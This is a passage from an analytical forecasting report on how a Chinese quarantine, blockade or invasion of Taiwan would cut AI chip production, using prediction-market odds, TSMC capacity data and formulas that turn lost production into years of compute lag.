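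Newer estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts TSMC at about 90% of world fabrication on 3- to 5-nanometer processes, though this figure includes the company's production in Arizona as well as Taiwan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also gives TSMC around 90% of the market for the processors in AI chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, write that Taiwan produces virtually all of the chips that train and run the leading models.

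*Artificial Intelligence* puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced packaging at roughly 90%, based on data from the research firm TrendForce. That share refers to CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method for AI chips.

T is the share of AI chips that need Taiwan for the processor, the packaging or both. It can't be smaller than Taiwan's share of either step alone. Multiplying the two shares would be a mistake because most AI chips go through both steps in Taiwan. China's separate manufacturing chain made about 6% of AI chips in 2025, which sets a rough upper limit of 94%. A range of 90–95% for T is reasonable for a conflict in the next year or two.

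### What fabs outside Taiwan make

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometer chips, including processors for Nvidia. The fab is still increasing output and now contributes to the company's profits (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC plans to start moving equipment into a second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and a third in September 2027, and it has begun preparing the site for a fourth. According to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), the second fab should begin volume production of 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027, and a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, should follow in 2028.

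The newest AI chips have moved beyond the 4-nanometer process. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all use TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Until the second Arizona fab opens, a conflict would leave American customers with a local source for only older designs.

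Even those chips still depended on Taiwan in early 2026, when Stratechery noted that TSMC had to send the chips it made in Arizona back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick described the same arrangement in August 2025 and judged that the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030.

To expand advanced packaging in the US, TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, announced a ten-year agreement in June 2026 for TSMC to buy advanced packaging and testing in Arizona. The Tribune's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in US* traces the deal to a 2024 memorandum that covered CoWoS. Amkor was still developing its Arizona campus then, so a forecaster shouldn't count Arizona's wafers as surviving production in a conflict that begins in 2026 or 2027.

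Arizona could make a real difference later. If Taiwan handles 90% of production today, and Arizona eventually makes 10% of the world's AI chips and packages all of them locally, a complete halt in Taiwan would remove 80% of world production instead of 90%. TSMC's plans are much larger than that, and in July it raised its intended investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion. However, Wei declined to give a firm schedule and said most of the timing would depend on the market and customer demand.

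Samsung and Intel could take over some of TSMC's work. Epoch AI estimates that the world supply of 3- to 5-nanometer wafers for 2025's chips was 3.2 to 3.5 million, of which TSMC made about 90%. That leaves roughly 320,000 to 350,000 wafers from other manufacturers, presumably mostly Samsung and Intel. The four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world supply, or around 400,000 wafers. By wafer count alone, the other manufacturers made almost enough in 2025 to supply those four companies.

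AI chipmakers couldn't have switched to them quickly. On the July call, Wei said that a customer has to learn the process, build test chips and prepare capacity, which he estimated takes about five years in total. He was answering a question about competitors, so he had reason to make switching sound hard. But Stratechery, which argues for stronger competition from Samsung and Intel, also says that getting a chip working on a new process takes years.

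It also describes the main problem for Samsung and Intel as a lack of demand from the companies that now rely on TSMC. This complicates Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's view that other fabs would have no free capacity. There may be some free capacity but too few designs ready to use it. An analyst on the July call said several American companies were already talking to TSMC's rivals. Any company that had finished its test chips before a conflict would be years ahead of one that hadn't started.

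The spare wafer capacity that AI would need has also grown. TweakTown's *TSMC is ramping up 2nm production* relays a Taiwanese press report that TSMC will make about 180,000 3-nanometer wafers a month by late 2026. The Decoder cites an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that AI takes just under 60% of that process's output this year. Together these figures imply that AI will use about 1.3 million such wafers a year, roughly four times what all the other manufacturers produced on advanced processes for 2025's chips. This is only a rough guide because it combines two separate estimates.

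### Taking capacity from phones and laptops

AI chips share their production lines with the processors in phones and laptops. In a shortage, chipmakers could shift some phone and laptop wafers to AI. The gain depends on AI's existing share of the wafers. If that share is *a* and a quarter of the remaining wafers move to AI, AI output rises by a factor of 1 + 0.25 × (1 − *a*) / *a*.

| Wafers counted | AI share | AI output after moving a quarter of the other wafers |
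|---|---|---|
| All leading-edge wafers, rough 2023 estimate | 0.5% | 51x |
| All 3- to 5-nanometer wafers, 2025 | 12% | 2.8x |
| TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, 2026 | 60% | 1.17x |
| TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, 2027 projection | 86% | 1.04x |

The last two rows count only the process that AI companies want most, so part of the jump from 12% to 60% comes from looking at a narrower group of wafers. AI's share is still clearly rising. When AI used 0.5% of leading-edge wafers, chipmakers could have replaced a large loss of AI chips by making slightly fewer phone chips. By 2027, TSMC's best-used process would have very little other production left to switch to AI chips.

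TSMC's revenue has shifted in the same direction. SemiAnalysis found that smartphones fell from 46% to 29% of the company's revenue while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 36% to 58%. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC reported 22% for smartphones and 66% for high-performance computing. High-performance computing also includes ordinary server processors, which AI companies need in growing numbers, so moving their wafers to AI accelerators could leave data centers short of those processors.

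SemiAnalysis calculates, according to The Decoder, that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers now used for smartphones to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7. At 2.3 H100e each, those TPUs come to about 3.5 million H100e, or 14% of the 25 million that Dean projected for 2026. Weak phone sales are already freeing TSMC wafers for AI, and the company is converting 5-nanometer tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometer chips.

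Those wafers come mostly from Taiwan's fabs, so they are no help if the fabs stop, but they matter in a partial disruption. Suppose power rationing cut TSMC's 3-nanometer output by a quarter and the company put AI customers first. If AI had been using 60% of the wafers, it could still get all it needed. If it had been using 86%, its supply would fall by 13%, even if phone makers got nothing.

Packaging has even less capacity that could be shifted to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. If a quarter of that capacity stopped, AI chip output would fall by at least a sixth, and by close to a quarter if the remaining customers were also making AI chips. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he welcomed alternatives from other companies. Freeing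 up phone wafers would therefore add few AI chips unless there was also capacity to package them.

### Values for the four cases

The values below are judgments for a conflict that starts in 2026 or 2027. "Low" means the least damage. For the three more severe cases, most of the limits on lost production come from the formula. A complete halt removes 90% of production if Taiwan handles 90% and other producers don't increase their output, 95% if Taiwan handles 95%, and 80% if Taiwan handles 90% and the others double their AI output. The low value for a blockade assumes that chip output falls by 40%, in line with the estimate for Taiwan's whole economy.

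The recovery time runs from the first restart until output returns to its level on the day before the conflict. The times for an invasion are placeholders until the forecaster estimates how fast companies can build new fabs. The investment column gives the change in worldwide spending on AI chips and fabs compared with the baseline. It is positive where governments respond by paying for new fabs.

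This worked example uses the middle values for an invasion that leaves the fabs standing, which are a 90% loss of production for two years. It also assumes a compute stock of 1 when the disruption starts and baseline growth of 2.2x a year. All four numbers are illustrative.

A forecaster should vary one column at a time before combining them, because a scenario with every high value is far less likely than one with any single high value.

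| Case | Estimate | Production lost | Time at that loss | Recovery time | Installed chips lost | Change in investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs quarantine | Low | 5% | 1 month | None | 0% | +5% |
| | Middle | 25% | 3 months | 1 month | 0% | 0% |
| | High | 60% | 1 year | 3 months | 0% | −10% |
| Blockade | Low | 35% | 2 months | 1 month | 0% | 0% |
| | Middle | 80% | 6 months | 6 months | 0% | −10% |
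| | High | 90% | 18 months | 18 months | 1% | −30% |
| Invasion, fabs left standing | Low | 80% | 1 year | 1 year | 0% | +10% |
| | Middle | 90% | 2 years | 2 years | 0% | −15% |
| | High | 95% | 4 years | 4 years | 5% | −40% |
| Invasion, fabs destroyed | Low | 80% | 2 years | 2 years | 0% | +20% |
| | Middle | 90% | 3 years | 4 years | 1% | −15% |
| | High | 95% | 5 years | 8 years | 10% | −50% |

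## Setting the probability and timing of a conflict

A forecaster needs a probability for each of these cases, but the published estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and events. Their deadlines range from a few months away to 2050, and the events range from an invasion to a landing on a small island. Converting each estimate to a yearly rate adjusts for the different deadlines.

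Suppose a forecaster gives a 14% chance of a serious conflict within five years. The 14% is illustrative. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly rate is:

1 − (1 − 0.14)^(1/5) ≈ 3%

The chance over ten years is then 1 − 0.86² = 26%, and over fifteen years 1 − 0.86³ = 36%. Tripling the 14% would give 42%, which is too high because it includes conflicts that start after one has already begun.

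### The latest odds

In the Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, casens (2022) asks forecasters for a probability at several dates. By November 2025, 886 people had responded, and the forecast was 10% by 2028, which seems to mean before January 1, 2028.

Prediction markets gave higher odds. TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 15.5%. On Manifold, which uses play money, the figure was about 22%, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. That post calls 22% a bit high and discloses a bet against it.

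Prices like these can overstate the probability of unlikely events. On Polymarket, a bet against an invasion costs 84.5 cents and returns a dollar if none happens by the end of 2027. A trader who believed the true chance was 10% would expect to earn only about 4% a year, which is a small return for tying up money for 18 months. The price could therefore stay at 15.5% even if most traders believed the chance was closer to 10%.

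For smaller incidents, modelers can use odds from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. It is connected with the company that trains "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, but anyone can forecast there, so its odds aren't those of a superforecaster panel.

The last column below assumes a constant risk between the date of the odds and the deadline. Manifold's rates are ranges because the only clue to the post's date is that it gives Xi Jinping's age as 72.

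| Event | Site | Date of odds | Deadline | Chance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | End of 2027 | 10% | 5% |
| Invasion | Polymarket | June 2026 | End of 2027 | 15.5% | 10% |
| Invasion | Manifold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | End of 2027 | 22% | 9–15% |
| Invasion | Manifold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | End of 2029 | 37% | 10–12% |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | End of 2029 | 13% | 3% |
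| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | End of 2029 | 40% | 12% |
| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | End of 2034 | 70% | 12% |
| Blockade of 24 hours or more | Polymarket | June 2026 | End of 2026 | 7% | 12% |
| At least 100 deaths in a China–Taiwan conflict | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | End of 2049 | 70% | 5% |
| Any lethal clash between the two sides' forces | Good Judgment Open | Jan 2026 | End of Sept 2026 | 16% | 22% |
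| Taiwan accuses China of landing troops on the Pratas Islands | Good Judgment Open | March 2026 | End of 2026 | 23% | 28% |

The close agreement between the two blockade rates is weaker support than it looks, because traders had put only about $22,600 into the Polymarket question and only 90 people had answered the one on Metaculus.

*Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts and scenarios published from 2013 to 2023. Many experts thought China was likely to use some kind of force within ten years, though not necessarily to invade, and forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low. These sources predate the recent purges in China's military and the second Trump administration, so current odds deserve more weight.

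### How the odds have moved

The probability of a conflict before a fixed date falls as the date approaches, even if forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk stay the same. Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026) reported in January that Polymarket traders gave a 13% chance of an invasion by the end of 2026. By May 8 the figure was 7%, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). With a constant yearly risk, it would have fallen to about 9% by then, so most of the drop came from the shorter time remaining. The same is true of a Metaculus forecast for 100 or more deaths before 2026, which fell from 10% in October 2024 to 1% a year later.

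In May 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 29% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. In July 2025, after more than two years without an invasion, the forecasts were almost the same, at 30% and 41%. Because fewer years remained, the implied yearly probability of an invasion up to 2030 had risen from about 5% to about 8%.

The estimated chance of an invasion by 2028 then fell from 20% in July 2025 to 15% in October (on casens's question) and 10% in November. The passage of time alone would have lowered it only to about 17%.

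Blockade odds, by contrast, rose. At the end of 2024, Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?* stood at 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035. In November 2025 it stood at 40% and 70%, which implies a yearly rate almost twice as high. Forecasters seem to have become less worried about an invasion in the next two years and more worried about a blockade in the next ten.

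### Which events would stop chip production

A forecaster can't use any of these numbers directly as the chance of a chip shortage. A clash that killed a patrol boat's crew would meet Good Judgment Open's criteria, and a naval battle that killed 100 people would meet Metaculus's, but the fabs could keep working through both. A landing on the Pratas, a group of small islands far from Taiwan's main island, would also leave the fabs untouched.

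Other conflicts would stop the fabs with few deaths. Metaculus forecasters gave a 70% chance to a full-scale blockade by 2035, and the same chance to 100 deaths by 2050. Different people answered the two questions, but the forecasts are consistent only if many blockades would end without much fighting. A forecaster who used deaths as a stand-in for chip disruption would miss those blockades.

Polymarket counts a blockade only if China uses force or the threat of it to prevent normal foreign commercial traffic at Taiwan's main ports or airports for at least 24 hours. A one-day closure would count, though it would barely reduce the year's chip output. Seizing or inspecting a single ship doesn't count unless it is part of an enforced pattern that denies access. If Chinese customs officers let most cargo through for six months and held back only chip-making chemicals and finished AI processors,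 the market could well resolve as "no" while AI chip exports collapsed.

Metaculus has a separate question on a customs quarantine, which shows that forecasters regard it as a different event. In November 2024, Metaculus forecasters also gave a 4% chance that before 2030 China would ban all imports from Taiwan except electronic parts, which are the goods that matter most here.

To get a rate for chip disruption, the forecaster multiplies the published rate of an event by the share of such events that would stop the fabs, then adds the rates of disruptive events that the question leaves out. If a third of blockades lasted long enough to stop most production for several months, the 12% annual rate for a blockade would give 4% a year. Adding 1% for quarantines aimed at chips makes 5%. The one-third share and the 1% are illustrative.

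Forecasters shouldn't add the probability of an invasion to the probability of a blockade, because an invasion would almost certainly come with a blockade, and they would count the same war twice.

The worked example describes a rarer event, an invasion that removes 90% of production for two years. If an invasion has a 5% chance each year, as Metaculus's latest odds imply, and 60% of invasions do that much damage, the rate is 3% a year. The 60% is also illustrative. Replacing the 5% with Polymarket's 10% would double the rate to 6%.

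### Does the risk peak in 2027?

Under a constant rate, every year is equally dangerous, whereas much of the public discussion assumes that the danger is concentrated around 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military.

The 2027 date gained attention in 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned that China might act against Taiwan within six years. CIA director William Burns later said that Xi had told the military to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this didn't mean he had decided to invade then. Because the date concerns capability, if China becomes able to invade in 2027, the risk should rise that year and stay higher afterward, since China would still be able to invade.

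The risk would peak only if something closed China's window of opportunity. The usual candidates are slowing growth, a shrinking population and Xi's age. These all act over a decade or more, so they would produce a long period of higher risk that fades in the 2030s.

Current and former US officials consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report from October 1 carried by The Straits Times. They point to delays in the PLA's readiness during Xi's anti-corruption campaign. They also think Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. They expect the risk to rise if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term, especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected.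 The annual US threat assessment found in March 2026 that China had no plan at that time to invade in 2027.

Three of Reuters' sources said Beijing might also wait for the 2028 US presidential election, though one official doubted the election would matter much. The same official said an invasion would probably be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings and that too much of what it requires is still missing.

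The purges support a later date, though they could also support an earlier one. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) considers an attack unlikely while only Xi and one other man remain on the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The PLA also hasn't adopted the joint training model it would need to coordinate a blockade or a landing. But ICDS raises the possibility that Xi removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack infeasible and preferred a deadline of 2035. In that case, Xi would have removed an opponent of an earlier attack.

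*The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argues that long-term investment in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, is hard to reconcile with plans for an imminent war. Fujian, where Liu grew up, is expanding an airport three kilometers from Taiwanese-held Kinmen and adding high-speed railways and industrial parks. This is some evidence against an invasion in the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, by which time the projects would have paid back part of their cost. The airport and railways would also be useful to an army.

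China's preparations, however, make an attack more feasible in any year, without favoring 2027 in particular. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* lists invasion barges, landing exercises with civilian ferries, and drills around Taiwan that could quickly turn into a real blockade.

The constant-rate assumption fits Metaculus's blockade forecasts well but not its invasion forecasts. The November 2025 odds of a blockade come to about 12% a year up to 2030 and 13% after that. The July 2025 odds of an invasion come to about 8% a year for 2026 and 2027, 6% for 2028 and 2029, and 3% for 2030 to 2034.

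The falling rate for an invasion could also come from uncertainty about China's intentions, so it doesn't prove that forecasters believed in a 2027 window. Suppose there is a 50% chance that China's leaders are willing to invade, in which case the risk is 6% a year, and a 50% chance that they never will. The risk in the first year is 3%. After ten years without an invasion, the chance that they are willing has dropped to 35%, and the yearly risk to 2.1%. The total risk over fifteen years is 30%, compared with about 37% at a constant 3% a year. So a long forecast based on a constant rate probably overstates the total risk somewhat, even if the rate is right for the first few years.

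The table below spreads the same 14% over 2027 to 2031 in three ways. The paths are illustrative.

| Path | Conflict by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, 3% a year | 3.0% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 14% |
| Peak in 2027 (8%), then 1.7% a year | 8.0% | 9.5% | 11.1% | 14% |
| Low in 2027 (1%), then 3.5% a year | 1.0% | 4.4% | 7.7% | 14% |

The three paths would give noticeably different answers to someone who expects very capable AI by 2029, but nearly the same answer to someone who expects it in the 2040s. The October 2026 reporting supports the last row. It also shows a weakness in the most quoted odds, which come from questions that end in December 2027. That is before Taiwan votes, so the odds leave out the period that US officials are most worried about.

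Taiwan's own decisions could also change the date of a conflict. A formal declaration of independence would cross Beijing's clearest red line. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that war would become highly probable if Taiwan tried to revive its abandoned nuclear weapons program.

### How AI progress changes the risk

The case that AI raises the risk of war rests on the United States losing more than China if a war stopped Taiwan's fabs. American companies buy most of the AI chips made in Taiwan, and US export controls keep the best ones out of China. If Beijing believed that AI would decide the balance of power and that the United States was about to win, stopping the fabs would be one of the few ways to slow the United States down.

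Such an attack would leave the chips already in American data centers untouched, so it would achieve little if those chips provided enough compute for the decisive AI system. It would do the most damage while compute was growing fast, so a government that understood this would have more reason to act in the late 2020s than after growth had slowed.

China might also use force to get chips for itself. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China could impose a blockade or seize outlying islands, without a full invasion, to win concessions such as looser export controls or access to technology from TSMC or ASML. These concessions would be worth more as AI becomes more valuable, which could lead China to impose a quarantine or a short blockade.

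The opposing view, called the "silicon shield", is that shared dependence on TSMC deters war. China gets much of its chip supply from Taiwan, and a war would cut it off. The United States and its allies need the same fabs, which gives them a strong reason to defend the island. On this view AI makes war less likely, because each advance makes losing the fabs more damaging.

AI affects the two halves of that argument differently. It gives the United States more reason to defend Taiwan, at least until fabs in Arizona can replace a large part of the supply. But export controls have already cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, so China has less to lose if that part of the industry is destroyed. Beijing is still restrained by the wider harm a war would cause and by its need for ordinary Taiwanese chips, though that need will shrink as Chinese fabs improve.

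Little evidence so far suggests that AI is driving the timing. The US officials in the Reuters report explain Beijing's likely schedule by military readiness and elections, and the report doesn't mention chips or AI. Liu's reasons for expecting restraint are also political and economic. For the next year or two, a forecaster can reasonably leave the rate unadjusted for AI.

Later, the rate could depend on how far AI has advanced. Suppose it is 3% a year for five years, then 6% for three years in which American AI systems are visibly pulling ahead. The chance of a conflict over the eight years is 29%, compared with 22% at a constant 3%. In a simulation, the higher rate should start when AI reaches a chosen level, so that it starts earlier in runs with faster progress. This link affects the chance that a conflict comes before very capable AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already raised their war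 estimate to account for AI progress, so a forecaster who borrows their 30% war factor shouldn't add a second increase.

### The argument from TSMC's share price

TSMC's share price could, in principle, give another estimate. A war might make the shares nearly worthless, so investors who took the risk seriously would pay less for them. In a simple model of a company whose dividends grow at a steady rate:

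price = next year's dividend / (r + h − g)

Here r is the yearly return investors require, g is the yearly growth rate of dividends, and h is the yearly chance of a conflict that wipes out the shares. With r at 10% and g at 6%, the shares are worth 25 times the dividend if h is zero, and about 14 times if h is 3%. A 3% yearly risk should cut the price by 43%. Because TSMC's shares are expensive, people who use this argument infer that investors think a war is very unlikely.

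Nobody can observe g, the dividend growth rate that investors expect. Expected growth of 9% a year with a 3% annual risk of war gives the same price as 6% growth with no risk. Demand for AI chips has made TSMC's growth fast and hard to predict, so a high price may reflect optimism about AI rather than a low risk of war.

Investors may also have little reason to price in the risk fully. Over a year, a 3% chance of losing 90% is an average loss of 2.7%, which is small next to the ordinary swings in a chip company's shares. Selling TSMC to buy Nvidia would give poor protection, since Nvidia depends on the same fabs. Investors also have less reason to protect their portfolios against a war between nuclear powers, because few would be worrying about their portfolios if one happened.

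The share price also reflects expected profits over decades. A three-month quarantine might reduce those profits only slightly and still delay a year's worth of AI data centers. Even an accurate estimate of h from the share price would therefore leave out most of the smaller disruptions.

Sudden changes in TSMC's share price are more useful than its level. If the shares fell 2% relative to other chip companies on a day when the only news was about Taiwan, and a war would destroy 80% of their value, then investors had raised their estimate of the eventual chance of war by about 2.5 percentage points. If the comparison includes a rival such as Samsung, which would gain orders if TSMC stopped production, the rival's shares might rise on the same news and make the change in the odds look larger than it was.

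## Turning lost production into a compute path: level drop or lost years of growth

To include a conflict in an AI forecast, a forecaster needs to know how much compute developers would have in each year after it starts. The most convenient measure is the compute lag, the number of years the compute stock is behind its baseline path. If developers have as much compute in 2031 as they would have had in 2029 without the conflict, the lag is two years.

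Let the baseline stock be 1 on the day the disruption starts, and let it grow by a factor of g each year:

baseline stock after t years = g^t

baseline production in a year = (g − 1) × the stock at the start of that year

In the worked example, the stock grows 2.2x a year, from 1 to 2.2, 4.84 and 10.65. This requires the industry to produce 1.2, 2.64 and 5.81 in those three years.

### Three formulas

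A level drop cuts the compute path to a fixed fraction of the baseline. If the fraction is k:

stock = k × g^t

lag = ln(1/k) / ln(g)

The lag formula, where ln is the natural logarithm, gives the number of years of baseline growth needed to make up the missing compute. If half the baseline compute is left and the baseline grows 2.2x a year, the lag is about 0.9 years.

Lost years of growth shift the whole later path by L years:

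stock = g^(t − L)

lag = L

Temporary slow growth means the stock grows by a smaller factor, h, for D years and then by g again:

lag after D years = D × (1 − ln(h) / ln(g))

If growth fell from 2.2x to 1.5x per year for two years, the lag would be about one year. If growth stopped completely, h would be 1 and the lag would equal the length of the stoppage.

While baseline growth is constant, a level drop and lost years of growth describe the same path. If compute grows by a factor of g per year, losing L years of growth leaves it at a fraction k = g^(−L) of the baseline. For example, losing 1.5 years of growth at 2.2x per year leaves compute at 31% of the baseline.

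Permanently slower growth causes a much longer delay than a one-time drop in level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares the two for the time horizon of AI systems, which was doubling about every seven months. Halving the time horizon would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by one doubling, or 0.6 years. Making each doubling take twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. The same arithmetic applies to compute. If the stock grew 1.8x a year after a war instead of 2.2x, the lag would increase by about three months every year, on top of the lag from the war itself.

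### The worked example after two years

In the worked example, production falls from 1.2 to 0.12 a year for two years, so the stock ends at 1 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 1.24, compared with 4.84 in the baseline.

lag = ln(4.84 / 1.24) / ln(2.2) ≈ 1.7 years

The lag is slightly shorter than the conflict because some chips still arrive. They raise the stock by 24%, which would normally take about three months.

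"90% of production" could also mean 90% of what the industry would have made each year. Surviving output would then grow with the baseline, to 0.264 in the second year, and the lag would be 1.6 years. Holding output at 0.12 suits a conflict in which the remaining producers are already running at full capacity. The difference is small over two years but would matter more in a longer war.

The stock of AI chips never falls in this example, because the chips in data centers keep working. But the baseline keeps growing, so the stock is 71% of the baseline after six months, 51% after a year and 26% after two years. Applying a level drop to 26% on the first day would remove three quarters of the world's AI chips from the model while they were still running. For AI forecast to arrive six months into the war, this would understate the available compute by almost a factor of three.

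### Where production restarts

After the second year, the path depends mainly on how much the fabs make when they reopen. If they restart at their pre-conflict pace and then grow 2.2x a year as before, production would be 1.2 in the third year and 2.64 in the fourth. If production instead returns at once to its baseline level, it would be 5.81 in the third year.

| End of year | Baseline stock | Stock, restart at old pace | Lag (years) | Stock, return to baseline production | Lag (years) |
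|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.12 | 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.84 | 1.24 | 1.7 | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 10.65 | 2.44 | 1.9 | 7.05 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 23.43 | 5.08 | 1.9 | 19.83 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 51.54 | 10.89 | 2.0 | 47.94 | 0.1 |

If production restarts at its old pace, the lag keeps growing for a while after the conflict ends, then settles near two years. The industry makes the same chips two years late, so the compute path shifts by two years. The 0.24 that arrived during the conflict soon becomes too small to matter.

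If production returns to baseline, the lag shrinks quickly. The world never makes up the 3.6 units lost during the conflict, but that gap falls from 74% of the baseline stock at the end of year two to 7% at the end of year five.

Assuming that growth restarts at its old pace makes sense if fabs were destroyed, because their owners would have to rebuild to the old output before they could expand. The industry would be repeating earlier growth.

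A return to baseline production is a reasonable assumption after a blockade that leaves the fabs undamaged, especially a short one. The middle estimate for a blockade is an 80% loss of production for six months. If we assume for simplicity that output then recovers immediately, compute lags its baseline path by nearly five months when the blockade ends and by about two months a year later.

A full return is much less plausible after a two-year blockade. Output would have to jump to almost five times its rate when the fabs stopped, which is possible only if companies had kept building and equipping new fabs during the blockade. They could have done so in Arizona or Japan, but not easily in Taiwan, where the machines couldn't be delivered. The worked example, an invasion that leaves the fabs standing, probably falls between the two columns of lags.

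A simple rule covers the cases in between. If production grows at the baseline rate after the restart, the lag eventually settles at:

lag = ln(baseline production at restart / actual production at restart) / ln(g)

If the fabs reopened at half of baseline production in the third year, for example, the lag would settle near 0.9 years. The stock at the end of the conflict doesn't appear in the formula because later production soon outweighs it. An estimate of the damage during the war is therefore not enough to determine the long-run lag, which depends on how far production is below baseline when the fabs reopen.

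A gradual recovery also adds to the lag. If output climbs steadily for two years after the worked example's conflict before reaching its old pace, and then grows 2.2x a year, the lag is about three years at the end of the fourth year and settles near four. Each year of recovery adds about a year to the lag, unless the industry later grows faster than it did before the war. If output instead restarted at the old pace and grew 3x a year rather than 2.2x, the gap would close in five years. How long recovery would take in practice depends on construction and equipment.

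The "old pace" could also mean either the old number of wafers or the old output in H100e, which differ if chips keep improving during the halt. At the 1.35x a year in Dean's forecast, the same number of wafers would yield 1.8x as much compute after a two-year halt, and the lag would settle near 1.2 years instead of two.

That is an optimistic limit, because much of the improvement comes from new manufacturing processes, which engineers develop in the fabs that a war would close. Dean expects Nvidia's Rubin chip to perform about 2.4x as well as the B200. He attributes 1.7x of that to TSMC's newer process, 1.2x to a larger chip and 1.1x to everything else. Chip designers could keep working through a war, but most of the gain would have to wait for the new process.

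### Chips made but held on the island

During a blockade, fabs might finish chips they can't ship. A model should count these chips separately and add them to the stock when shipping resumes.

If Taiwan's fabs kept running for the first three months of the worked example's conflict and stored their output, they would accumulate 0.27, a quarter of their normal 1.08 a year. Releasing those chips at the end of the second year would raise the stock from 1.24 to 1.51 and cut the lag from 1.7 to 1.5 years. The benefit would fade over the next few years, because production at the restart would still determine the eventual lag.

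Stored chips matter more in a short blockade. In the six-month case, if the fabs had made and stored half of the missing chips, releasing them would cut the lag at reopening from nearly five months to about two.

Many of the stored items would be parts awaiting packaging, though. After a blockade stopped deliveries, the packaging lines in Taiwan would run out of high-bandwidth memory. The fabs could keep making processor dies for as long as their own supplies lasted, and memory would pile up in South Korea. The dies would still need packaging when shipping resumed, so a forecaster should add these chips to the model over several months, at the rate the packaging lines could finish them.

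In an invasion, China could seize the stored chips, or they could be destroyed before reaching their buyers. A forecast should therefore count none of them toward American developers' compute unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise.

Chips that have already left Taiwan initially have the opposite effect. If installation takes three months, the compute in use keeps growing for about three months after exports stop, and it stays flat for three months after they resume. The lag is about the same size but starts a quarter later, which matters only for AI that is due within months of the conflict.

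### When baseline growth slows

A level drop and lost years of growth stop being equivalent when the baseline growth rate changes. Europe 2031, for example, projects a slowdown from about 2.2x a year to 1.25x.

Suppose a war cuts the compute stock to 30% of baseline. If baseline compute grows 2.2x a year, the stock is 1.5 years behind. If baseline growth then slows to 1.25x a year and the stock stays at 30% of baseline, the lag grows to 5.4 years without further disruption. If the war instead delays the whole compute path by 1.5 years, the lag stays at 1.5 years and the stock recovers to 72% of baseline as growth slows.

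| Baseline growth a year | Lag if 30% of compute is left | Compute left after losing 1.5 years | Compute left after 90% loss for two years | Lag after 90% loss for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.1 years | 19% | 16% | 1.7 years |
| 2.2x | 1.5 years | 31% | 26% | 1.7 years |
| 1.75x | 2.2 years | 43% | 38% | 1.8 years |
| 1.25x | 5.4 years | 72% | 67% | 1.8 years |

The last two columns repeat the worked example at different growth rates. The share of compute left varies from 16% to 67%, but the lag hardly changes. When production almost stops, the stock of compute barely grows, so it falls almost a year further behind the baseline each year, whatever the baseline's growth rate. A forecaster who takes an outage estimate from another model should therefore use the lag. A fraction such as "26% of the baseline" only makes sense together with the growth rate it came from, and estimates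 of recent growth range from about 2.2x to 3x a year.

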